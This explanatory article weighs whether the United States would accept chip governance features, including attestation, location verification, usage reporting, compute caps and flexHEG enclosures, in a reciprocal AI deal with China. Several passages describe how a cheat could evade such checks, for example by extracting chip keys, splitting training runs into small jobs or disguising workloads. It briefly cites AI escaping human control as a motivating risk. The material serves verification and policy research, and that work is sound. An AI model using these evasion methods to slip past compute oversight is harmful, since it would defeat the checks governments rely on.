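# Would the United States accept governance features on its own AI chips in exchange for China's?

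## What a reciprocal deal would put on each side's chips

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are data-centre processors built to train and run AI models. The largest models need thousands of them working together for weeks or months, so chips are one of the few parts of AI development that an outsider can count. Researchers have therefore proposed that an agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI should rely partly on governance features, which are functions in a chip, its firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs it) or its server that let an outsider check or limit how the owner uses the chip. The United States could require these features on American chips sold to China. It cannot require them on the chips that China makes for itself, and the Chinese government is unlikely to do so if only Chinese products carry them.

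If Huawei's chips must prove their identity and report how their owners use them, must the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon do the same? No agreement has yet settled this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey of proposals for such features, placed the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

### Who designs, makes and owns the chips

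Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, and AMD is its main American rival in selling them to other companies. Several hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) also design their own, including Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. They install these mainly in their own data centres and rent out time on them. Most of the manufacturing happens abroad, mainly at TSMC in Taiwan. Ansari notes that, as of 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel produced the most advanced logic chips, and fewer than two dozen factories in the world made chips below the 14-nanometre generation. The leading factories depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Hyperscalers own much of the American fleet, and large AI developers and neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) own much of the rest.

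In China, Huawei designs the Ascend line, and Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also design chips. SMIC, a Shanghai company, is the leading domestic manufacturer. Analysts disagree about how far behind these products are. Of two assessments that Ansari cites, one puts Chinese chipmaking generations behind in key segments, and the other finds domestic chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Chinese data centres also hold American chips, both legally imported and smuggled. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 article, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A deal would therefore have to define covered chips by their computing power, not their maker's nationality, so that it included both Ascends and smuggled Nvidia chips.

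How far an inspector can rely on a chip also depends on whether the company that designed it also owns it. When a neocloud runs Nvidia chips, Nvidia is a separate company that can vouch for them to a third party. But Google designs, owns and operates its TPUs, and Huawei runs a cloud business on its own Ascend chips. In those cases, the company under inspection would also be the one vouching for the hardware.

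### Three obligations and how ready they are

A deal could place three obligations on the owner of a covered chip: to prove the chip's identity, condition and rough location; to report how much computing the chip did and of what kind; and to stay within a compute cap. Ansari's survey sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, on a scale of four steps. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or working prototypes exist. "Near-term" means that engineers have work to do but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers ideas that are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear route to construction. The ratings that bear on a deal are these:

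| What the deal would ask for | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|
| Signed proof of identity and firmware | Near-term with existing commercial security; requires R&D to withstand a state |
| Rough location from signal delay | Near-term by software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Usage estimates from cloud records | Currently deployable |
| Operation counter inside the chip | Requires R&D |
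| Recognition of AI training from power and network data | Currently deployable with a cooperative operator; near-term against an evasive one |
| Proof of training by rerunning parts of it | Requires R&D |
| Limit on a training run | Currently deployable through reporting; requires R&D for enforcement by hardware |
| Limit on links between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
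| Register of all chips | Near-term |
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable |

Ansari drew the ratings from published literature, took the more cautious view where authors disagreed, and tested no hardware. The ratings reflect what engineers have described publicly, so a chipmaker's unpublished work could be further along.

### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip that proves the chip's identity and the state of its firmware or software to someone elsewhere. It relies on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The private key stays in the chip and produces signatures, which anyone with the matching public key can check. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the procedure on Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre chip, in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*.

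In the factory, Nvidia burns a unique key into fuses on the chip and issues a certificate for the key. When the chip starts, code that nobody can alter loads the firmware and checks that Nvidia signed it. The start-up process also derives a second key to sign reports, and the first key certifies it. The chip then holds measurements of its own state as hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and altering even one bit of the file changes the hash completely.

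To check the chip, a verifier sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip must return a signed report tied to that number, so the owner cannot pass off an old report from before a firmware change. The H100's report has room for 64 measurements and also includes data identifying the driver and firmware versions. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the chip up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own stored copy of the root so that a doctored driver cannot supply a false one. It checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. Finally, it compares the measurements with Nvidia's published reference values, and a single mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

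The owner reveals fairly little through attestation. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which documents the fields of an attestation result, lists fields including the driver version, the firmware version and whether the measurements matched. The model, the training data and the task stay private. For the same reason, a treaty partner would learn little about AI development from attestation alone, since a chip with the correct firmware can train anything. Its main use in a deal would be to support the other obligations. For example, a count of operations can be trusted only if the firmware that produced it is the firmware both sides agreed on.

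Today the results go to the customer or to the manufacturer. In Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres, Nvidia checks the evidence on its own servers and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. Under a deal, the results could go to the other government, a joint office or an international agency. Every step depends on a certificate, a server or a reference value that belongs to the manufacturer. Commercial customers can ignore this, but a Chinese verifier would have to trust Nvidia, and an American verifier would have to trust Huawei. Outsiders also find the system hard to examine. Gu and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM, could not establish which of two processors on the H100 writes the attestation report, because Nvidia's patents and a company presentation identify different ones. This is harmless for a cloud customer, but a foreign government deciding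 whether to trust the report would probably want the design documents.

Much of the American fleet could meet a basic attestation requirement without new hardware. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, found that chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, and that Google already remotely verified that the chips in its data centres had not been compromised. However, Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, although it also monitors the older Hopper chips. Ansari reports that Nvidia's protected mode does not yet cover work spread over several chips, which would exclude every large training run. That limit seems to be easing, since Google Cloud now documents a type of Nvidia attestation report that covers several GPUs at once.

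All of this assumes that the private key stays secret. Chipmakers designed these protections for cloud customers who distrust the cloud operator, and they do not defend against someone who opens the chip package in a laboratory. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access could extract the keys. Ansari responds that protection need not be perfect. Tampering should instead leave traces that inspectors can find, which is the standard nuclear inspectors work to, and in Ansari's view laboratory attacks on single chips would be hard to repeat across thousands.

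### Location verification

Once a chip can sign a message, a verifier can also work out roughly where it is. A landmark server at a known address sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. A round trip of 1 ms therefore leaves time for 200 km of travel in all, 100 km out and 100 km back, so the chip is within about 100 km of the server. For a round trip of *t* milliseconds the greatest possible distance is

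*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 km.

Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is in Singapore. A reply after 2 ms puts the chip within 200 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms over fibre. The owner can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one is inconclusive. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald making the same point, that the measurement lets officials rule out that the chip is further away than it should be. A cautious verifier would assume 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in air, in case a cheat replaced part of the route with radio links. A 1 ms reply would then put the chip within 150 km.

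Cables take detours and equipment adds delay, so accuracy in practice depends on the network. The published figures range from about 20 to 60 miles (32 to 97 km):

- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another news site.
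- The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location verification on advanced American chips, gives about 50 miles.
- FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, from a think tank that also supports the bill, gives a median of about 60 miles.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because a best case and a median can both be right. All three describe the method in general, and none was measured on Nvidia's deployed tool. The closest thing to a figure for that tool is an Nvidia official's remark, in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, that it is on par with other internet-based location services.

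Such accuracy is enough to show which country a chip is in, at least away from borders, which is what export controls require. Under a deal between Washington and Beijing, each side would already know that most of the other's chips are on the other's territory. It would want to know whether they are in the declared buildings, which is harder to establish. The method locates a chip only to within a circle 30 km wide or more, which is too wide to distinguish neighbouring data centres. It also cannot show who is using a chip, which matters when the owner rents it out.

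The owner reveals the chip's identity and region but nothing about its work. In the version Nvidia built, its own servers do the timing. Under a deal, the other party or a joint body would own the landmarks, and data centres would have to accept their signals. The cost is small by industry standards. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for several dozen landmarks, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide. Existing Nvidia chips would need only a firmware update. According to FAI, a small team of software engineers built a working prototype on the H100 in a few weeks from readily available software.

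### Usage reporting

Under usage reporting, owners would tell an outside body how much computing they did on covered chips and what kind. They could report a count of operations, let the body classify their workloads, or let it rerun declared work. Each option gives the body better evidence than the one before but requires owners to give up more secrecy.

Computation is usually counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Cloud companies could produce an estimate now, because they already record chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw to bill customers. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, working at 40 per cent of that rate for 90 days, complete about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic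 risk. The recipient would learn the size of the job but not its content. But each provider's records cover only its own business, and they leave out companies that run chips on their own premises.

A counter inside the chip would close that gap. The H100 already has performance counters that track FLOP, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, and software could in principle forward the readings. But Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. A sturdier design spreads small security circuits across the chip, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The obstacle is how long this would take. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would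 need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. A programme that began in early 2027 would reach that point between mid-2032 and 2035.

Workloads need to be classified because a compute total does not distinguish training a new frontier model from forecasting the weather or running a customer-service chatbot. The recipient, or software that both sides trust, classifies them by looking at power consumption, network traffic, memory use and the activity of the chip's cores. In one study such classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the operators were cooperative. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on deliberately disguised workloads. A cheat can also split the work up. A RAND analysis that Ansari cites calculated that the developers of BLOOM, a language model that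 took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, could in theory have hidden the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Classification therefore requires collecting reports from many owners in one place, and a detailed record of when each of them trains and on what scale would be commercially valuable to a rival.

Rerunning part of the training goes furthest. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme in which firmware on the chips regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. The firmware stores a hash of each snapshot or sends the hash to a server that the verifier trusts. The hash commits the owner to those weights without disclosing them. Inspectors later examine the logs of a sample of chips. They take one snapshot, repeat the declared training steps that followed it, and check that the result agrees with the next snapshot. An owner who lied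 about the run would have to invent a training history that passes this check wherever the inspectors apply it.

Whoever repeats a stretch of training needs its weights, data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposed that the two sides do this checking on a neutral computing cluster they both agree on. A zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically proves a statement without revealing anything else, would avoid disclosing these secrets even there, but it takes far too much computing at this scale. Current chips can save and hash snapshots with ordinary software, but making the protocol secure against cheating is still a research problem.

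### Compute caps

A compute cap can limit the operations in one training run, how owners connect their chips, or the number of chips a party holds.

A limit on training runs comes closest to addressing what worries most advocates of a deal, because it applies to the making of a powerful model. The owner would report the size of its largest runs to a regulator or a treaty body, or supply a signed statement that none exceeded the limit. Existing law already uses such thresholds and relies on figures that developers supply themselves. The parties would need the counters described above to check those figures or to halt a run at the limit. Even perfect counters would leave loopholes. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, enlarge a model after a first run below the limit, or let a model compute for longer when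 it answers. It can also train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that complies, although a complete count would catch the large model's training.

Another option is to limit the links between chips, because large training runs depend on very fast connections. The US Commerce Department once asked for comment on a rule that would keep communication outside an authorised group of chips below 1 gigabyte per second. Nvidia's links between H100s carry up to 900 gigabytes per second. The owner would disclose little beyond which chips are in each group, and could still use small groups for other work. CNAS suggested that the exporter should be able to update the limits as training methods change. No existing chip has such a limit built in, although operators could restrict the network outside the chips sooner. Limits are also becoming less useful as developers find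 ways to train over slower connections. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and Ansari cites research in which large-scale training used a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Nobody has yet calculated how low a limit would have to be to stop frontier training, or how much legitimate scientific computing it would also stop.

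Limits on total holdings need the least new technology. The parties would keep a register of every covered chip from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would visit data centres to check the register against the chips installed there. Attestation would make the count harder to falsify, because no two chips could validly present the same identity. A register is practical for American designs because few factories make advanced chips, but for Chinese designs it would require production records from SMIC and any other domestic manufacturer. The drawback is that each party would have to reveal how many covered chips it has and where it keeps them, including any used by its military or intelligence services.

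### Verification and automatic enforcement

Most of these obligations can be limited to verification, in which the other side receives evidence and governments decide how to respond to any breach it shows. Under automatic enforcement, the hardware itself stops the work. One proposal, offline licensing, would let a chip do a set amount of work under a signed licence and cut it to 1 per cent of its performance when the licence expired.

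*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a single design, called flexHEG, that could do either. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, general-purpose processor called the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the instructions and data passing in both directions. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys, and it can also be set to destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Because that circuit works independently of the guarantee processor, nobody can trigger it remotely.

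To verify how a cluster was used, its guarantee processors keep signed records of the work and combine them into one general claim, such as that the owner trained a model with less than a stated number of FLOP. The recipient learns that the claim is true without seeing the exact figure, the code or the data. In principle, this would resolve much of the conflict between usage reporting and secrecy. The design is open-source so that both governments could examine it.

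For enforcement, the same processor runs firmware with a set of rules, and blocks work that breaks them. The rules might require a licence above some amount of computing, or the consent of several states before a large new training run. Petrie and colleagues treat this mode as optional and leave open who would write the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. They also suggest that the processor could disable the chip unless it installs an update at regular intervals, say every three months.

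The same hardware can serve verification or enforcement. If an American company accepted a guarantee processor for reporting alone, a later update could turn it to enforcement, so the company's protection would depend on who may sign updates. American supporters of location checks have already had to distinguish verification from enforcement in the domestic debate. The CAIS Action Fund points out that the text of the Chip Security Act rules out reading the bill to require a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to have weaker security and less sophisticated rules. A software update could not add the enclosure to existing chips. According to Ansari, nobody has published an estimate of how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a second processor.

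### Reciprocal deals and one-sided inducements

Under a reciprocal deal, American, allied and Chinese chips would be subject to matching requirements. If Huawei must supply a signed firmware report for every Ascend chip above the agreed threshold, then Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon must make the same report possible for their chips. China or a joint body would receive the American reports on the same terms as Washington receives the Chinese ones. The deal could be light, requiring only attestation and rough location, or heavy, requiring usage reports and caps.

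In a one-sided inducement, only China's chips carry obligations. In return, the United States makes some other concession, such as letting China buy goods that Washington now withholds. American data centres would operate as before.

A rule that Washington imposes on American chips for its own purposes would not be a reciprocal deal. If the Commerce Department required every exported Nvidia chip to report its location, the data would go to American officials, and China would have no right to see the data and no obligation in return.

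## The case for matching obligations

The argument for a reciprocal deal has four steps. Limits on dangerous AI work will fail unless they cover China's chips. China makes chips of its own, and no other government can order it to add governance features to them. China will not accept features that expose only its side. American and allied chips must therefore carry matching features.

The argument comes mainly from researchers who study verification, or how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. They worry about dangers that cross borders, such as AI that helps terrorists build weapons of mass destruction or AI that escapes human control. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call the obstacle an assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may both prefer a deal but neither can be sure that the other will keep its word.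 They quote Vice President JD Vance, who told an interviewer he did not know whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might continue. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues similarly that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

### Limits that leave China out

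A country that acts alone may gain little safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developers were careless. A state that takes care with its own systems still faces the danger from everyone else's, and it has weakened its own industry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would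 probably catch up in a couple of years.

The limits need not amount to a halt. Baker and colleagues list other possible rules, including regular tests of frontier models for security risks and public disclosure of the computing used in training. To check compliance with any of them, an inspector would need much the same evidence of which models, data and code ran on large clusters. China's clusters would therefore matter under almost any rule on frontier AI.

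Matching obligations would matter less if the American lead were long and secure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights preserve that lead. Washington could then govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. A six-month lead leaves little time for that, and there is little sign that the gap has widened since the MIRI estimate. In September, Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Chinese models were by some measures just as capable as American ones.

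A harder problem for supporters is that Washington may not want the limits at all. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter article from the American think tank SCSP (2026), reports that neither government agreed to slow anything down at the September 2026 summit, and that President Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". But in July 2026, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing the frontier of automated AI development. The case for matching obligations therefore applies only to a government that wants limits, which would have to accept such obligations to get them.

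### China's own chips

China's independence from American suppliers matters only if its own chips can train large models. In *Divergence without divorce*, Chen and Chen (2025), two researchers at the Intellisia Institute in Guangzhou, judge that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of Ascend chips into one system, performs on par with Western alternatives. Their assessment is generous, and they wrote the article for a think tank that the state-owned China Daily runs. But the argument does not depend on their assessment, because enough Chinese chips can train a large model even if each is slower than Nvidia's.

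The United States has some leverage, so "cannot be compelled" is too strong if it means otherwise. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of shared benefits and even cyber or physical attacks as possible responses to a violation. They suggest that states could use the same leverage to bring others into an agreement, but note that these measures would harm both sides.

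Another weakness of pressure is that most verification needs help from the state under inspection. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Attestation would require Huawei to publish accurate reference values and protect its keys, and a government that had signed under duress could let the company do this badly.

Huawei would have a starting point in Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing each other the data. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the chip designers that have built or announced some version of it. They expect existing versions, including Nvidia's, to be hackable.

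### The H20 summons

The best-known evidence that China would reject one-sided features concerns an American chip, Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market to comply with US export restrictions, as Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) explained. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over alleged backdoors, or hidden ways to access or control the chip.

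The regulator gave two reasons for its suspicion in a statement quoted by TRT World (2025). American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features on exported advanced chips, and, according to the regulator, American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit documents. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

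Even a proposal from the lawmakers counted against the chip, which suggests that Beijing would regard a real location feature as a security threat if an American company held the keys and signed the updates. The regulator also treated tracking and remote shutdown as one problem. American supporters of location checks insist that the two are separate, and they would have to persuade Chinese officials of this too.

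The episode does not show that the H20 had a backdoor, or how Beijing would respond to a feature on Huawei's chips, with Chinese keys, in exchange for the same feature on Nvidia's. The regulator was dealing with foreign chips in Chinese data centres, and the published statement did not mention mutual features. The regulator may also have had a commercial motive, since a government that wants its companies to buy domestic chips has reason to cast doubt on imported ones, whatever it thinks about equal treatment.

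The summons also shows a weakness in the case for reciprocity. If Nvidia and Huawei chips both had to report their location, a Chinese data centre full of H20s would still run Nvidia's firmware, and its owner would have the same reason as before to fear a hidden function. Equal obligations would not remove that fear unless each side could also examine the design and block changes to it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse accept this. They list unilateral control among the serious pitfalls of such hardware and want a quorum of authorised parties to approve any change to the rules in the open-source flexHEG design.

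### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Chinese officials have more recently objected to a one-sided proposal from a company rather than from Washington. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, published an essay in which he called for a global slowdown and said it would require cooperation with China. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and sought a crackdown on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, answered that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its governance. Amodei's plan would have had China slow down while remaining under export controls, so the reply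 fits the view that Beijing will not accept restraint on unequal terms. But Guo did not say what equal terms would be, or mention verification.

Chinese scholars have gone somewhat further. Chen and Chen want enforceable mechanisms that put multilateral cooperation ahead of unilateral restrictions, and they suggest transparent supply chains, third-party auditing and international standards. These could support a reciprocal deal, but the article does not discuss governance features on chips. The closest work to a joint position is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western scholars. It discusses verification through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and calls for research on verification that both countries can trust, but it does not present a finished agreement. Some of the mechanisms are more mature than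 others, and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more testing and more contact with public authorities.

No English-language source appears to report an official Chinese offer to put governance features on Chinese chips if the United States puts the same features on its own, though such an offer could exist in Chinese documents or private diplomacy. Washington does not seem to have made such an offer either. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in September 2026, the proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

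This silence is only weak evidence that China would refuse, since much of the technology does not exist yet and a government has little reason to announce a concession before anyone has asked for it. Still, the claim that Beijing would accept matching features remains untested. The H20 summons and Guo's reply suggest only that it would reject features that expose China alone.

China might not want limits on any terms. SCSP describes the main Chinese debate as one between control and speed. The Communist Party wants to keep control of information and social order, while the economic ministries want companies to adopt AI quickly. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. It began with political security, including the use of fake audio and video to sharpen social divisions. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter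 data governance, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing development. SCSP also finds a smaller Chinese community working on loss of control and other frontier risks, but judges that it has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

### Why American and allied chips

Even if China would certainly refuse one-sided features, some concession other than matching features might change its mind, and the United States might find that concession easier to make. The bargaining argument therefore supports reciprocity only if China values American obligations more than anything else Washington could offer.

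Many supporters have a second reason to want matching obligations. If the danger is an AI system that nobody can control, an American company could cause the disaster as easily as a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues hold that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. On that view, checks on American chips serve the deal's purpose and would be worth having even if China did not ask for them. Someone who worries mainly about what Beijing would do with powerful AI would see the American obligations only as a concession. People can therefore disagree about reciprocity even if they agree on every fact about chips.

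The deal would have to include every country with large clusters, including American allies, because computing is easy to rent. Baker and colleagues warn that a state outside the agreement could misuse its own data centres or rent them to a party that wanted to evade the rules. If Japan were exempt, for example, an American developer could do its largest training runs there.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a separate party to an agreement. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement that covers Taiwan's nuclear activities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

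### What four proposals ask of the United States

Baker and colleagues' study, Scher and Thiergart's catalogue of mechanisms and the MIRI draft treaty, all mentioned above, set out in detail how an agreement could operate. So does *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues. All four would put American companies under inspection as well as Chinese ones.

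| Proposal | What binds both sides equally | Where the sides differ |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip inspections or location checks; limits on training runs; checks on model tests | No difference in the rules; export controls could limit how many other countries must join |
| Baker and colleagues | Declarations of large clusters and their use; identical monitoring devices | Each state's own intelligence gathering |
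| Harack and colleagues | Shared rules on data-centre computing, with each state both proving and checking | Transfers of chips or knowledge, where the recipient must show that it is not misusing them |
| Scher and colleagues | Training limits, chip registers, inspections and a veto each | No difference between the two; other members start without a veto, and non-members get no chips |

The basic American obligation would be to declare large computing clusters and what was run on them. Under Baker and colleagues' framework, this would apply to any organisation that owns or uses the equivalent of thousands of high-end chips. The declarations would include model weights, training data and code, in a form that the other side could test but not copy. The other side would then check that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the known clusters did nothing else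 of significance, and that no large clusters were missing from the declaration. A cheat would target whichever check was easiest to defeat, so the agreement would be only about as reliable as that check.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to carry out these checks, which they call layers. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two others use separate devices, either taps that sample the data passing between chips or sensors that measure quantities such as power. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each country's intelligence services. An agreement that combined several layers would not collapse if one failed.

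The layer inside the chips would give the clearest view of what they are doing, but rivals would distrust each other's chips, as they would with attestation. If the existing security proved too weak, owners might have to replace their chips. Baker and colleagues give the example of replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, which would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices could avoid much of that cost, because owners could attach some versions to chips they already have. They also offer the most literal form of equal treatment, because each country's companies would have equipment approved by the other country in their data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same designs, which should be simple, open-source and possibly developed jointly. The inspected side would guard against espionage by overseeing how the devices were made, scanning them, taking a random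 sample apart and limiting how much data they could send. The inspecting side would guard against tampering by using sealed enclosures and checking a sample of them.

Identical rules could still produce unequal evidence. Baker and colleagues treat state suppression of whistleblowers as a problem a programme would have to solve. If Chinese engineers faced greater danger for speaking out, the same whistleblower rule would reveal more about American companies than about Chinese ones.

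Physical inspection could begin before most of this technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Remote location checks would intrude less. Since developers can spread a training run over many sites, inspectors might have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Limits on the links between chips could reduce that work. For instance, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an external link fast enough to send text answers to users but too slow to share the updates that training requires.

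Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. One version of this verification would need purpose-built hardware in the data centres, and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where they could test sensitive models and data in private. The researchers deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work. This raises the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal information an adversary could exploit. The United States would face this trade-off in its own military data centres if the agreement covered them.

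The MIRI draft is the most demanding proposal. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is about a thirtieth of the total for 10,000 H100s in the earlier example. Both countries have already passed that level. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Either could refuse, so a Chinese official could block a training run in a Google data centre and an American official could block one at Alibaba.

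To make these limits enforceable, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities that inspectors can enter. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. At that rate they would need almost two years to reach 10^24, so breaking the ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be slow. Owners would also have to give at least 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips between sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take possession of private chips by eminent domain, its power to acquire property for public purposes, and compensate the owners.

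A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the inspections.

The four proposals are not fully independent. Aaron Scher of MIRI worked on three of them and the American researcher Miles Brundage on two. None lists an author at an institution in China, so their agreement that the rules should be mutual is not evidence that Beijing would sign. The proposals differ on how much the United States would lose. Baker et al. and Harack et al. describe ways to check whatever rules the parties choose, and some of those rules would leave the American lead largely intact. Scher et al. acknowledge that the United States would give up that lead under their draft, but consider this a smaller risk than a race to superintelligence.

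## The case for paying China instead

Washington controls several things that China wants, and it could offer them in return for governance features on Chinese chips without accepting such features on American ones. No government or research group seems to have published a full plan for this exchange. The case for it rests on what the United States would avoid giving up and on the export powers the executive branch already has.

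### What Washington would keep

Paying China instead would place no restrictions on American developers or the American military. No foreign inspector would enter an American data centre, and only China would face the trade-off between transparency and security. People who want checks on American companies regardless of any deal with China would count this as a loss.

A payment would also need little new law. A reciprocal deal would place duties on companies that have no business with China, such as a cloud company that rents chips only to American start-ups. If the payment took the form of chips, the American rules would affect only companies that chose to export them. Under a 2018 law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, can already attach conditions to its licences. Its January 2026 rule opening the way for sales of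 a stronger Nvidia chip to China took effect on publication. Congress could narrow this freedom, and the proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would give it a say over such exports.

Finally, Washington could release the chips in batches, each after a successful check on Chinese hardware, and end the sales if a check failed. It would lose only the batches already delivered, whereas under a reciprocal deal it could not take back what inspectors had learned about American data centres. But ending sales would cost the seller money. Nvidia recorded $4.5 billion in charges related to the H20 in the quarter when Washington banned sales of the chip.

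### Easier exports for chips with security features

The closest thing to a worked-out model concerns countries other than China. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that BIS restrict insecure chips more tightly than secure ones to give chipmakers a commercial reason to add security features.

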